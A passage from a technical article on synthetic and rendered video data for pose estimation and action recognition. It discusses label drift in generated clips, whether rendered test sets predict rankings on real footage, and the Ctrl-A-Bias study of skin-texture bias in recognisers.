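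The movements came from two datasets of real videos: Toyota Smarthome, which mostly shows older people at home, and NTU RGB+D, which was filmed in a laboratory. From each dataset, the team chose 16 actions and five clips per action. They estimated the body, hand and face pose in every clip and applied it to 15 avatars, each placed in front of three still backgrounds. This gave 16 × 5 × 15 × 3 = 3,600 videos per dataset.

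The avatar looks more like a filmed person than most rigged 3D characters do, and it follows the pose parameters directly. The team chose it over diffusion models such as Animate Anyone because those models don't guarantee control of the pose. The software can still misestimate the pose in the source clip, and the team found that some finished videos deviated from the original movement.

They trained two networks from random starting weights, a version of ResNet adapted for video and SlowFast, using 225 real clips per action, with or without the same number of synthetic ones. The test used 50 real clips per action:

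| Network | Dataset | Real only | Real + synthetic | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Toyota Smarthome | 20.5% | 51.2% | 30.7 |
| ResNet | NTU RGB+D | 8.7% | 43.0% | 34.3 |
| SlowFast | Toyota Smarthome | 38.4% | 55.6% | 17.3 |
| SlowFast | NTU RGB+D | 26.8% | 36.3% | 9.5 |

These are large gains over very weak baselines. Random guessing among the 16 actions would score 6.25%, and the team found that ResNet had trouble learning anything from the real NTU clips. They trained each model for five passes through its data, so adding the synthetic clips also doubled the training steps, from 4,500 to 9,000. Training longer on the real clips alone might have produced part of the improvement. A network already trained on Kinetics would probably start from a much higher score and gain less.

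In further ResNet tests with only one real clip per action, adding 200 synthetic ones raised accuracy on NTU from 7% to 14%. With five real clips, it rose from 7% to 23%. The one-clip result is less impressive than it looks, because the synthetic videos re-enact five real recordings per action, so the network had access to more than one example of each movement.

Objects remain a problem, as they were for SURREACT. The actions include drinking from a bottle and using a phone, but ExAvatar cannot transfer the bottle or the phone. REMAG's older neural renderer, based on Liquid Warping GAN, avoided this problem by using objects from Blender, but recognisers trained on its output were less accurate than those trained on Blender's.

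### Recognisers tested on Sora's version of real movement

A diffusion model has more freedom than an avatar to change the movement. *Non-verbal Real-time Human-AI Interaction in Constrained Robotic Environments* (Costea, Marcu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how much such changes matter. Its networks use only the positions of 17 joints in each frame, over two seconds of movement, to classify the person as enthusiastic, laughing or happy to see someone.

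The team trained four small networks on 437 real clips. They also made a second version of each network, which they first trained on 90,000 skeleton sequences from MotionLCM, a program that generates movement from text. They tested both versions on video from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 3.

For one test set, they drew the skeletons from the real clips, gave them to Sora with a text prompt, and used the MediaPipe software to find the joints in the resulting video. If Sora had followed the skeletons perfectly and MediaPipe had made no mistakes, the joints would have come back unchanged. A second set used skeletons from MotionLCM in the same way, and the Veo set used only text. The table shows accuracy without and with pre-training:

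| Test clips | CNN-LSTM | LSTM | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 91.7 → 94.8% | 100 → 100% |
| Sora, from real skeletons | 45.8 → 38.3% | 45.5 → 44.3% | 48.0 → 36.7% | 46.7 → 46.0% |
| Sora, from MotionLCM skeletons | 31.3 → 28.4% | 32.7 → 50.0% | 40.0 → 43.9% | 35.7 → 48.2% |
| Veo, from text | 39.3 → 51.7% | 61.2 → 59.5% | 63.4 → 55.4% | 53.1 → 53.7% |

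Pre-training lowered the accuracy of all four networks on Sora clips made from real skeletons, but two of the losses were about a point and could easily be chance. Costea and colleagues suggest that Sora "re-renders" human motion so that it differs from both real movement and MotionLCM's. Pre-training helped three of the four networks on Sora clips made from MotionLCM skeletons, so Sora seems to preserve some of the character of the original movement.

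The drop from real clips to Sora's versions is far larger than the effect of pre-training. Without pre-training, the networks scored 92 to 100% on real clips and 46 to 48% on Sora's versions, where guessing would score 33%. The scores on real clips are probably inflated. The team cut each clip into 16 overlapping segments that started one frame apart before dividing the segments into training and test sets, so almost identical segments could end up in both.

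Sora may have changed the gestures, their timing or the framing, or MediaPipe may have misread the joints. Comparing joint positions before and after generation would have shown how much they changed, but the study reports only the networks' performance.

### What a moved wrist does to a label

Suppose a generator draws a waving performer's wrist 5 cm from its recorded position. If the forearm is 25 cm long, its angle in the video differs from its angle in the label by about 11 degrees. A pose estimator trained on the clip would learn to predict the wrong angle for the forearm shown.

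An error of 50 mm in one joint, averaged over SMPL's 24 joints, adds 2.1 mm to MPJPE. That is slightly more than the 1.9 mm difference on 3DPW between CLIFF trained on real images and CLIFF trained on rendered ones. Random errors would partly cancel out over many clips, but if the generator consistently drew hands too close to the body, the network would learn that error.

Labels for individual pixels are even more sensitive to position errors. If a wrist 6 cm wide appears 5 cm to the side of its label, the two overlap by only 1 cm, so the intersection over union falls to 1/11, or 9%. In video, drift can also make the labelled speed wrong. If the wrist drifts an extra centimetre per frame at 24 frames per second, the video shows 24 cm per second of movement that the label lacks.

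The action label "waving" stays correct because the hand still swings from side to side above the shoulder. Smaller differences distinguish other actions. SURREACT's network already confused clapping with rubbing hands together, and if a generator doesn't separate the hands between claps, the label "clapping" becomes wrong too.

Some uses of generative models even encourage such changes. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (Izadpanah, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gives a video model five poses from an animation and lets it generate the movement between them. The paper accepts departures from these poses if the result is more natural. An animator may welcome that, but anyone who keeps the original animation as a label will have a label that doesn't match the video. A fuller description of the body leaves the model less to invent. *ReMoVe* (2026), for example, supplies a rendered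 SMPL-X mesh and its depth in every frame.

### Measuring the label error

This drift is difficult to measure because it requires first estimating the pose in the generated video. Izadpanah and colleagues warn that the faults they measure may come from the 3D reconstruction instead of the video model. The best 3D estimators are wrong by several centimetres on average, about the same as the wrist error in the example.

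*PoseDreamer*, which makes still images, uses the more reliable 2D estimators instead. The team generate an image from an SMPL-X body, find the joints in it and compare them with the joints of the original body projected into the picture. Each visible joint scores

exp(−d² ÷ (2s²κ²)),

where d is the distance between the two positions, s is the size of the person and κ is a tolerance for that type of joint. A perfect match scores 1, and the image's score is the average over the joints.

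On 1,000 test images, the average score was 0.874. The team then ranked images made from the same pose by this score and trained the generator to favour the better ones, which raised the average to 0.927. They discarded any image that scored below 0.8, including one in which the generator had swapped the left and right legs. Together with checks for crowds and head direction, this cut the dataset from 800,000 images to 500,000. Without the filtering, the average surface error of a network trained on the images rose from 104.4 mm to 111.1 mm on one real test set and increased slightly on two others.

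The filter catches large errors but not a displaced wrist. With the usual 17 joints, an image could have three joints completely wrong and still score 14/17, or 0.82. A hand drawn 5 cm too close to the camera might barely change the score, since the check uses only 2D positions.

Training results fit this weakness. Adding BEDLAM's rendered images to a set of real ones gave a lower MPJPE on 3DPW (72.9 mm) than adding generated images (75.5 mm). Training with the generated images gave slightly better results for locating 2D joints in everyday photographs (82.4% versus 81.8% on COCO). The two sources also differ in poses and cameras, so label errors may not explain the whole 3D gap.

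*BodyBridge* (2026) examines this problem in video translated from driving simulators, where the result can look plausible as a whole but change a pedestrian's pose. It presents the first evaluation of such video against the simulator's exact body poses. Adding body structure to the generator's scene-geometry input improved the poses of nearby people. Clips with more faithful poses also tended to give better pedestrian detection, so changes in pose may matter even when the task is only to find a person.

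### Training on generated video with recorded labels

Other teams already train on such clips. In *World2Motion*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rendered recordings of people handling objects and sitting on chairs, then used the renders to guide the video model MiniMax-H3. They kept the original motion as the 3D label and made two versions of each clip with different appearances. By their counts, about 19,900 of the 20,812 training clips came from this process, and the rest were real videos with estimated motion.

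The resulting system produces video and 3D motion together. In tests of the finished system, the two differed by an average of 67.5 mm per joint, as measured by a pose estimator. This figure does not measure how closely the training clips matched their labels. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that accurate contact with objects remains difficult.

*Joints, Camera, Action! Co-Generating 3D Motion and Video for Arbitrary Rigs* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. The team rendered animated 3D models, including animals and robots, over a checkerboard floor, then used a video-editing model to replace the floor and backdrop with a suitable scene. They compared the figure's silhouette before and after editing, rejected clips in which the camera had drifted, and used a vision-language model to catch errors such as a person walking on air. They retried failed clips with different random noise. The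 final set has 118,000 videos of 43,000 models. The silhouette comparison misses some errors, because an arm can move in front of the chest without changing the outline.

A model that generates the motion label along with the video doesn't solve the problem either. *All modalities are equal, but video is more equal* (Rahamim, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) found that in such models the video strongly influences the motion, but the motion only weakly influences the video. Extra training to strengthen the motion's influence on the video cut the disagreement between the two, measured as a normalised joint error, from 0.197 to 0.148.

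### Repeatability and cost

Unlike a conventional renderer, a generative model may alter the face, the lighting or the movement when only the description of someone's jacket changes. Reusing the same random noise can reproduce a clip, but it doesn't prevent these other changes. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) therefore uses BEDLAM's renderer for controlled tests of bias.

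Generation can be much cheaper, however. *PoseDreamer* puts its pipeline's computing cost at about $4,000, and estimates that BEDLAM's 111 outfits alone would cost $11,000 to $27,000 at public rates for 3D artists.

Teams that need exact labels can also use a generative model to create the movement and a conventional renderer to draw it. NVIDIA's *Improving Synthetic Data Augmentation and Human Action Recognition with SynthDa* blends real movements with ones generated from text, then renders the result in Blender. The blended movement may be unnatural, but its pose labels are still exact.

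## Rendered test sets and whether their rankings hold on real footage

A conventional renderer's exact labels are as useful for testing as for training, because the tester doesn't have to estimate the right answers. But the purpose of a rendered test is to learn how a system will do on real video. The test might predict a system's real score, how several systems rank, or the conditions in which a system fails, and it can predict one of these well and another poorly. SURREAL's network, for example, scored 69.1% on rendered figures and little more than 40% on real images. The rendered score predicted the real one badly, but one network's result can't show whether the test would have ranked several networks correctly.

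Suppose that four action recognisers have these accuracies on real video and on two rendered tests:

| System | Real video | Rendered test 1 | Rendered test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 62% | 66% |
| B | 74% | 55% | 70% |
| C | 69% | 51% | 68% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 58% |

On test 1, every system scores 18 to 20 points lower than on real video, but the ranking stays the same. On test 2, the average drop is only about 5 points, but A falls from first place to third. This could happen if A relies on something that the second renderer draws badly, such as fingers. Although test 2's scores are closer to those on real video, a team that used it to choose a system would pick B, which scores six points lower than A on real video.

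Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's places in the two lists. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. For test 2, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the squares add up to 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

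With few systems, a high rank correlation can easily occur by chance. Four systems have only 24 possible orders, so a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the real order exactly. With six systems, a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.83 or more about 3% of the time.

To check whether a rendered test predicts failures on real footage, a researcher has to split the scores by condition. If a system loses 20 points when the rendered camera moves overhead, the researcher can then check whether it also loses accuracy on real overhead video. A rendered test can reveal such a weakness even if its overall scores are lower than those on real footage and it ranks the systems in the wrong order.

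### ViHASi: testing on outlines

*ViHASi* (Ragheb, Velastin and colleagues, 2008) presented rendered data for testing action recognisers that work from silhouettes. The dataset has 20 kinds of action, nine actors and up to 40 synchronised cameras, according to *Action Datasets and MHI* (Ahad, 2013).

A silhouette shows only which pixels belong to the person, so it doesn't matter how realistically the renderer draws skin, fabric patterns or shading. The outline depends on the body, the pose, the cut of the clothes and the camera, all of which software could already control in 2008.

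Silhouettes from real video are less clean because the program that separates the person from the background can make mistakes, such as counting a shadow on the floor as part of the body or leaving a hole where a shirt matches the wall. Ahad points out that such mistakes lower a recogniser's score, and that ViHASi's accurate silhouettes avoid them. The test therefore measures only recognition. Anyone who plans to install a camera also needs to know how well the program separates people from the background, which depends heavily on lighting and texture.

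Ahad lists recognition rates of 98.7%, 98.5% and 97.6% on ViHASi. A range of 1.1 points is hardly enough to rank the methods, and Ahad warns that the groups used different combinations of cameras, actors and actions.

The book's tables also give real-video results for two of the three approaches. One scored 98.5% on ViHASi but 77.3% on IXMAS, a real dataset of 13 actions filmed by five cameras. The other scored 97.6% on ViHASi and 94.7% on Weizmann, a simpler real dataset filmed by a single static camera. The first dropped about 21 points and the second about 3, so the drop depends heavily on which real footage the rendered test is meant to represent.

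ViHASi's 40 cameras make it better suited to finding failures. On IXMAS, which has five cameras, one method scored between 54% and 70% on four of them but only 33.6% on the fifth. Those scores are enough to identify a bad viewpoint, but with ViHASi a researcher could also trace where around the body the accuracy starts to fall.

### Test sets with withheld answers

AGORA (2021) tests pose and shape estimation on still images. Its figures are commercial scans of clothed people, so the folds and outlines of the clothing are real. Each scan captures one moment, and AGORA contains no recorded movement, so it cannot test systems that rely on how a body moves.

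Black and colleagues reserved 5% of BEDLAM's crops, about 50,000, for testing. They released the test images but withheld the 3D bodies, so nobody can train on the answers. Other researchers submit their estimates to a server that calculates the errors automatically.

Black and colleagues used the AGORA and BEDLAM test sets to evaluate a version of CLIFF that also estimates hand poses. They did not use RICH for this because its hand labels are less reliable than its body labels. Rendered tests are most valuable where real labels are poor, but poor labels also make these tests hardest to check against results on real footage.

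Tesch and colleagues set aside 161 bodies (10% of the total) and 597 motions (13%) for BEDLAM2.0's test set. They used these to render 1,824 sequences in five new environments, for a total of 449,061 images. The same bodies and motions may also appear in the training images, but without labels. This overlap doesn't help a network that learns only from labelled figures, but one that also learns from unlabelled video may have trained on footage of the test bodies moving. The original motion recordings are also public in AMASS, although retargeting changed them for the test set.

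PACE, an older rendered test set, also uses motion from AMASS, which it applies to scanned people filmed by a moving camera. It has only 25 sequences, so it was used for evaluation and not for training. Each sequence counts for 4% of the average, so one unusual sequence can reverse the ranking of two systems with similar scores.

The evidence that training on BEDLAM2.0 improves estimates of body shape also comes from the dataset's own test set. Tesch and colleagues used a rendered test because the standard real ones have too little variety in body shape. They put the true and estimated bodies in a T-pose, matched their scale, and measured the distance between their surfaces. CameraHMR's error was 8.9 mm after training on BEDLAM and 7.2 mm after training on BEDLAM2.0.

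BEDLAM2.0's wider range of body shapes may explain the improvement, and that variety should help with real people too. But the test figures also came from the same production process as the BEDLAM2.0 training figures, which gives a network trained on BEDLAM2.0 an advantage that would disappear on real photographs. Black and colleagues had measured shape on two real datasets, SSP-3D and HBW. Repeating the comparison on those would show how much of the gain carries over to real people.

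### Six networks on rendered and real tests

Tesch and colleagues also ran GVHMR and PromptHMR on the rendered test, each trained on BEDLAM, on BEDLAM2.0 and on both. The same six networks have scores on three real datasets, so it is possible to compare the orders. The table gives MPJPE on the rendered test in millimetres, followed by each network's place on all four tests, with 1 for the lowest error:

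| System and training data | Error on rendered test | Place, rendered | Place, 3DPW | Place, EMDB | Place, RICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptHMR, both | 55.7 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| PromptHMR, BEDLAM2.0 | 57.2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| GVHMR, both | 62.0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| PromptHMR, BEDLAM | 63.0 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| GVHMR, BEDLAM2.0 | 66.1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| GVHMR, BEDLAM | 98.6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

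Based on these rankings, the rank correlation between the rendered test and each real test is 0.60 for 3DPW, 0.54 for EMDB and 0.31 for RICH. With only six networks, all three correlations could be due to chance.

The real tests agree with one another no better. The correlation is 0.54 between 3DPW and RICH, −0.09 between 3DPW and EMDB, and −0.20 between EMDB and RICH. One reason is that the networks' errors are so similar. On 3DPW, only 0.4 mm separates the first four. No rendered test could match all three real rankings when they differ this much, so testers have to specify the kind of real footage on which a ranking should hold.

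The six networks also differ in how closely their training data resembles the rendered test. Training GVHMR on BEDLAM2.0 instead of BEDLAM cut its error by 33% on BEDLAM2.0's test but by only about 4% on each real test, so the rendered ranking was correct but greatly exaggerated the benefit. For PromptHMR, the rendered ranking held on 3DPW and EMDB but not on RICH, where training on BEDLAM gave the lower error. Even the correct rankings are weak evidence, since a network trained on BEDLAM2.0 would be expected to do well on BEDLAM2.0's test.

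Training on rendered figures does not guarantee an advantage on rendered tests. Black and colleagues quote the HSPACE paper, which describes an earlier dataset with 100 rigged people and reports that networks trained only on synthetic data did not do best even on synthetic tests.

A fairer comparison pairs GVHMR and PromptHMR models trained on the same data, so that neither has an advantage from the renderer. PromptHMR had the lower MPJPE in all three pairs on the rendered test. Across the three real datasets, it had the lower MPJPE in four of the nine comparisons, so the rendered ranking held about as often as expected by chance.

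### A reversed order with a likely cause

The disagreement is much larger for the person's path through the world, measured over 100 frames as before. On the rendered test, GVHMR's error was 440 to 502 mm and PromptHMR's was 781 to 802 mm, depending on the training data. On EMDB, PromptHMR had the lower error in all three pairs, at 194 to 211 mm against 273 to 285 mm for GVHMR. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between the rendered test and EMDB is −0.60. On RICH, the two systems had almost equal errors.

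Tesch and colleagues attribute PromptHMR's trouble to zooming. PromptHMR relies on a program that estimates the camera's position and rotation from the video, and such programs usually assume a fixed focal length. If the focal length doubles during a shot, the person appears twice as large, just as they would if the camera moved from 10 metres away to 5. The program can therefore register the zoom as a 5-metre camera movement. GVHMR uses only the camera's rotation, so a zoom affects it less.

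The size of the gap is consistent with this explanation. About 9% of BEDLAM2.0's videos include a zoom. If the test set has the same share, and the two systems are equally accurate on the rest, PromptHMR's error on the zoomed clips would have to be about 3.8 metres larger than GVHMR's to explain the gap. That is possible, because doubling the focal length can look like 5 metres of movement. Separate scores for clips with and without zooms would settle the question, but the team doesn't give them.

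If the explanation is right, the rendered test revealed a real weakness that hardly affects scores on EMDB. The rendered test's ranking might then be the better guide for sports broadcasts, where operators zoom all the time, while EMDB's would be better for footage shot with a fixed lens. Averaging over both kinds of clip hides this difference, so a rendered test is more informative when its makers report results for each camera movement separately.

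### Looking for failures instead of ranks

The image generator STAGE can change a person's clothing or body mass while keeping the pose the same, so it can directly test how either one affects a pose estimator's error. If the error is 70 mm for a person in a T-shirt and 85 mm for the same pose in a long coat, the coat probably added 15 mm, because the pose is equally difficult in both images.

This works only if the generator keeps the pose, so the tester should either check the joints in each image, as *PoseDreamer* did, or use a conventional renderer.

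Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, needs no labels. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether it does. For example, if an estimator places the left wrist 200 pixels from the left edge of a photograph, it should place the right wrist 200 pixels from the right edge when the photograph is flipped from left to right. If it doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

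The method needs no labels, so it works on ordinary real video. However, it misses errors that are the same in every version of an image. For example, an estimator that always places the knees 3 cm too high will also do so in the flipped photograph, so it will pass the test.

In rendered video, a tester can change things that are fixed in a finished recording, such as the camera position. If the virtual camera moves 30 degrees around a person whose elbow is bent at 90 degrees, a model's estimate of the elbow angle should stay the same. If the estimate goes from 92 to 115 degrees, it depends on the viewpoint. The tester also knows the true angle from the renderer, so they can tell that the second estimate is less accurate.

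Rendered tests like these can reveal a weakness, but they don't show how often it will matter, which depends on how many people in the real footage wear long coats or stand at an awkward angle to the camera. They also can't prove that a real coat would have the same effect. To check, the tester could film a few people doing the same movements with and without a coat, and see whether the error changes in the same direction as in the rendered test.

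### CRONOS: repeating a rendered test with real objects

*CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) applies this kind of check to a test of how well video generators predict how objects move. The test includes no people, but the method would suit human movement too.

The test set has 2,025 videos, rendered in the Unreal Engine, in which an object falls off an edge, hits another object or passes behind one. The videos of each event vary the scene, the type of object, its appearance or the camera position while the other settings stay fixed. A video generator received a text description and the first frame, or the first few, and had to produce the rest. Its video succeeded only if it passed five checks, including a stable background and plausible physics, and no object vanished.

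To see what makes a generator fail, the team calculated its sensitivity to each kind of change:

sensitivity = average change in quality between versions ÷ average change between random repeats.

A sensitivity above 1 means the change had a larger effect than chance variation. For falling objects, MiniMax-H3 had a sensitivity of 0.48 to a new appearance and 1.24 to a new camera position, although moving the camera does not alter the fall.

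Begiristain and colleagues then imitated the three events with real objects and generated 315 videos with seven of the models. These are the success rates when the models received a single frame:

| Model | Rendered scenes | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 36% | 16% |
| Wan2.2 | 20% | 7% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 19% | 9% |
| Cosmos2.5-2B | 12% | 4% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 6% | 2% |
| MAGI-1 | 2% | 0% |
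| CogVideoX1.5 | 2% | 0% |

Only Wan2.2 and Cosmos3-Super swap places in the ranking, which gives a rank correlation of 0.96. But every success rate falls by more than half, so the team's conclusion that the gap between rendered and real scenes is small holds much better for the ranking than for the success rates.

The 0.96 also makes the agreement in order look more certain than it is. If the 315 videos were divided equally, each model produced 45, and the success rates correspond to 7, 3, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 successful videos. From second place to fifth on the real scenes, each model is one video ahead of the next. The results support placing MiniMax-H3 at the top and MAGI-1 and CogVideoX1.5 at the bottom, but a few more recordings could easily change the order in between.

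All seven models kept the shape and appearance of objects more stable on the real scenes than on the rendered ones, but six of them scored lower on plausible physics. HunyuanVideo-1.5 rose from last place in physics on the rendered scenes to fourth on the real ones.

Part of the fall in plausibility may come from errors by the judge, Qwen3-VL, a model that analyses images and video. It answered ten yes-or-no questions about each clip, such as whether the object hit the ground. The score is 1 ÷ (1 + number of wrong answers), so one wrong answer cuts it from 1 to 0.5. Cosmos3-Super's average fell from 0.91 to 0.61. If no clip had more than one wrong answer, the share of clips with a mistake rose from 18% to 78%. A single question that Qwen3-VL misjudged more often in the real scenes could have caused much of that rise. People could answer the same questions for a sample of clips from both sets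 to check whether Qwen3-VL is equally reliable on each.

The re-recording tested the models' ranking more thoroughly than the causes of their failures. Begiristain and colleagues found similar mistakes in the real and rendered examples, such as objects that deform or stop for no reason, but they report no sensitivity scores for the real scenes. Their finding that camera position strongly affects quality is therefore based only on the rendered videos.

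### The same check for human movement

Motion capture allows a closer match between real and rendered clips than CRONOS had, because a studio can film a performer with ordinary cameras while recording the markers. Panev and colleagues did this with 15 people for REMAG. If a team also built a digital double of each performer and a model of the studio, it could render every performance from the real camera's position. Each real clip would then have a rendered version with almost the same movement, viewpoint and clothing. The double would also need to wear the markers, since they are visible in the real clip.

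With such pairs, the team could check all three kinds of prediction. The average difference in accuracy would show how far the rendered scores are off, and running several systems on both sets would show whether they rank in the same order. For failures, the team could count how often a system gets both clips in a pair wrong. Suppose it fails on 30 of 100 real clips and 40 of their rendered partners. If the failures were unrelated, it would fail on both clips in about 12 pairs. If it failed on both in 27 pairs, the rendered clips would have revealed 27 of the 30 real failures, or 90%.

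The test would need many more than 45 clips. For a system that is right 70% of the time, chance typically moves the score by about 7 points in a test of 45 clips and by 1.4 points in a test of 1,000. A system tends to get clips of the same person right or wrong together, so the number of performers also matters, as the uneven results from REMAG's groups of three people showed.

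## Ctrl-A-Bias: testing action recognition by changing one attribute

Rendering makes it possible to change one detail of a clip and leave the rest alone. This makes it easier than with real footage to test whether an action recogniser treats people differently because of their skin colour. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert built a dataset called Ctrl-A-Bias for this purpose and described it in April 2026 in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*. They ran five recognisers already trained on real video, without further training, on rendered clips that were identical except for the figure's skin.

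Human actors could not provide such clips, because no two people turn a cartwheel with the same timing and joint angles, and nobody can repeat their own cartwheel exactly. If a recogniser labels a light-skinned actor correctly and a dark-skinned one incorrectly, the cause may be a difference in movement, such as a bent knee. In Ctrl-A-Bias, the figure has the same pose in every frame whatever its skin colour, so if the recogniser's answer changes, the change in skin colour caused it. This is a single-attribute intervention, in which the tester sets one property of the input and holds the others fixed.

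### How the clips vary

All five recognisers were trained on Kinetics-400, a dataset of 306,245 YouTube clips showing 400 actions (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017, *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*). To find actions that occur in both Kinetics-400 and BEDLAM, the team compared the two sets of labels using SBERT, a language model that measures how close two phrases are in meaning. They chose 20 actions, including jogging, clapping, yoga, golf and drinking.

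Each action has ten variants, with a random body and outfit from BEDLAM. The team rendered every variant with seven skin textures, from two camera positions and in front of three panoramas:

7 × 20 × 10 × 2 × 3 = 8,400 clips.

The clips last 4 to 10 seconds and show one figure filmed by a fixed camera. Rendering them all took 30 to 36 hours.

The textures come from the company Meshcapade, which sorts them into categories labelled "african", "asian", "hispanic", "indian", "middle eastern", "south east asian" and "white". According to *Are we SMPLy biased?* (Băltărețu, 2025), the master's thesis behind the study, each category has between 3 and 12 textures for each sex, and the program picks one at random. A texture covers the whole body, including the face, so the people in two clips can differ in eyebrows or lips as well as skin tone.

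The team first used one texture to find the camera position and background that gave the best average accuracy for each action. This took 1,200 clips, with 200 variants in each of six settings. They then compared all seven textures in only the chosen settings, using 1,400 clips, a sixth of the dataset.

### Camera and background

The near camera was about 1 metre from the figure and showed it from the waist up. The far camera was about 6 metres away and showed the whole body. With the near camera, recognisers did worse on cartwheels, jogging and yoga, where the limbs leave the picture, but better on drinking and crying.

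The backgrounds were an autumn park, a grey city square and a bright stadium. Accuracy on jogging and cartwheels was similar in all three, but accuracy on golf and celebrating depended heavily on the background. The park made the recognisers more likely to predict a few actions, such as golf, whatever the figure was doing.

The thesis gives each model's accuracy in the best and worst settings:

| Model | Best settings | Worst settings |
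|---|---|---|
| TC-CLIP | 38% | 6% |
| MViT | 12% | 1% |
| SlowFast | 10% | 1% |
| X3D | 7% | 0% |
| Slow | 4% | 1% |

TC-CLIP adapts CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, to video. Slow is the half of SlowFast that processes few frames per second. The team judged the predictions of Slow and X3D to be nearly random and left both models out of the skin test.

A network that predicted "golf" for every clip would score 5%, because golf is one of 20 equally common actions. Slow scored lower than that and X3D only slightly higher. Both models easily beat random guessing among 400 labels, which would be right 0.25% of the time, but that baseline is too low for a model that predicts a few labels much more often than the rest.

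The scores of the models the team kept are not much more reassuring. If each score covers 200 clips, SlowFast recognised 20 and X3D 14, so only six clips separate a model the team kept from one they dropped. Choosing the background separately for each action also inflates the scores. A network that ignored the figure and gave one fixed answer for each background would score 15%, more than MViT or SlowFast, if its three answers were all among the 20 actions and each action got the background that suited it. The overall scores therefore don't prove that MViT and SlowFast recognised any movement, though they probably did recognise some, given the steady results for jogging and cartwheels.

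A rendered test with one arbitrary background would therefore have been a poor substitute for a real test. TC-CLIP's accuracy on the same movements varied more than sixfold with the background panorama, so a low score could be due more to the choice of panorama than to the model.

### Recognisers also fail on real mimes

Low scores on rendered clips may come from missing objects and people rather than from the rendering. BEDLAM's figures handle no objects, so in Ctrl-A-Bias a person drinks without a glass, dribbles without a ball and hugs without a partner. Recognisers also do badly on real people miming.

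Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) collected *Mimetics*, a set of 713 real clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions. A network that scored 74.5% on ordinary Kinetics clips scored 8.6% on the mimes. Where neither an object nor the scene gave a clue, it scored 4.5%.

In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested a network with the same design as Slow on these mimed clips. It scored 6.3%, close to Slow's 4% on Ctrl-A-Bias, so much of Slow's failure may come from missing objects and unhelpful scenery, though the two tests cover different actions.

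When Zhou and colleagues let the network choose from only five labels, it scored 57.6% on the mimes, compared with 20% for guessing. It had learned something about movement that the 400-label score did not show. Scoring Ctrl-A-Bias again with only its 20 actions as possible answers would need no new clips and might make Slow and X3D usable.

The rendered test's finding about backgrounds also holds for footage of real people. Zhou and colleagues used videos of a person doing one action in front of the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The network predicted the person's action in 11.7% of these videos and the action associated with the background in 26.2%.

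### Counting changed answers

To measure the effect of skin, the team calculated a divergence rate for each pair of textures:

divergence rate = motions with a different answer ÷ all motions compared.

If a recogniser is tested on 200 motions and changes its answer on 30 of them when the texture changes from "white" to "african", its divergence rate is 30/200, or 15%. Each additional changed answer adds half a percentage point.

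A recogniser that ignored skin would score zero, but all three scored above zero. TC-CLIP, the most accurate, changed its answers most often for every pair of skin textures. The team suggest that improving accuracy may reduce fairness.

TC-CLIP may use more of the 400 labels than MViT and SlowFast do, which would be a less worrying explanation. A network that labels every clip "golf" has a divergence rate of zero, but that doesn't make it fair. MViT and SlowFast were wrong on about nine clips in ten, and if they often predicted the same few labels, changing an attribute would rarely change their predictions.

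The rate also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Suppose that 14 of the 30 changes are of that kind, 8 make a correct answer wrong and 8 make a wrong answer correct. Accuracy is then the same for both textures, although the divergence rate is 15%. If instead 15 changes made a correct answer wrong and 1 made a wrong answer correct, the divergence rate would be the same, but one group would be at a clear disadvantage. The paper's appendix includes charts of changes in correctness, but the main analysis uses all changes.

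Some changed answers may not be mistakes. Kay and colleagues point out that a Kinetics clip can show two of the listed actions at once but carry only one label, so they prefer to check whether the right label is among a model's top five answers. A small change in a recogniser's scores can swap its first and second choices and so change its answer.

### Twenty-one comparisons

The team then asked whether any pair of textures caused significantly more changes than the others. Seven textures form

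7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 pairs.

At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Over 21 pairs, that is about one false alarm per model (21 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 ÷ 21, or about 0.0024. Multiplying each p-value by 21 and keeping the 0.05 threshold is equivalent, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.21 and is no longer significant. Several pairs had significant results before correction, but nearly all of these lost significance afterwards. The team conclude that they found no significant bias between specific pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's mention of "systematic errors across groups".

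But the test could easily have missed a real difference. In a simple comparison of two rates, each based on 200 separate motions, a pair would need a divergence rate of about 33% to stand out from one at 20%. The actual number is smaller than 200 because the team reused some motions with different clothes.

The test also detects only pairs that stand out from the others, so a recogniser that changed its answers equally often for every pair would pass, however often that was. The team acknowledge that models can be sensitive to appearance in general without being biased against a particular group.

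The team's chart appears to list the pairs from highest to lowest divergence. The first ten are exactly those that combine "african" or "indian" with one of the other five categories, presumably the pairs with the greatest contrast between dark and light skin. This hints at an effect of skin tone that testing the pairs one by one can miss. The ten pairs are not independent evidence, since each includes one of the same two categories. If two of the seven categories stood out by chance, the probability that they would be these two is 1 in 21. A single test of whether answers change more as the difference in skin tone grows would use the data better than 21 separate tests.

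### A cartwheel labelled capoeira

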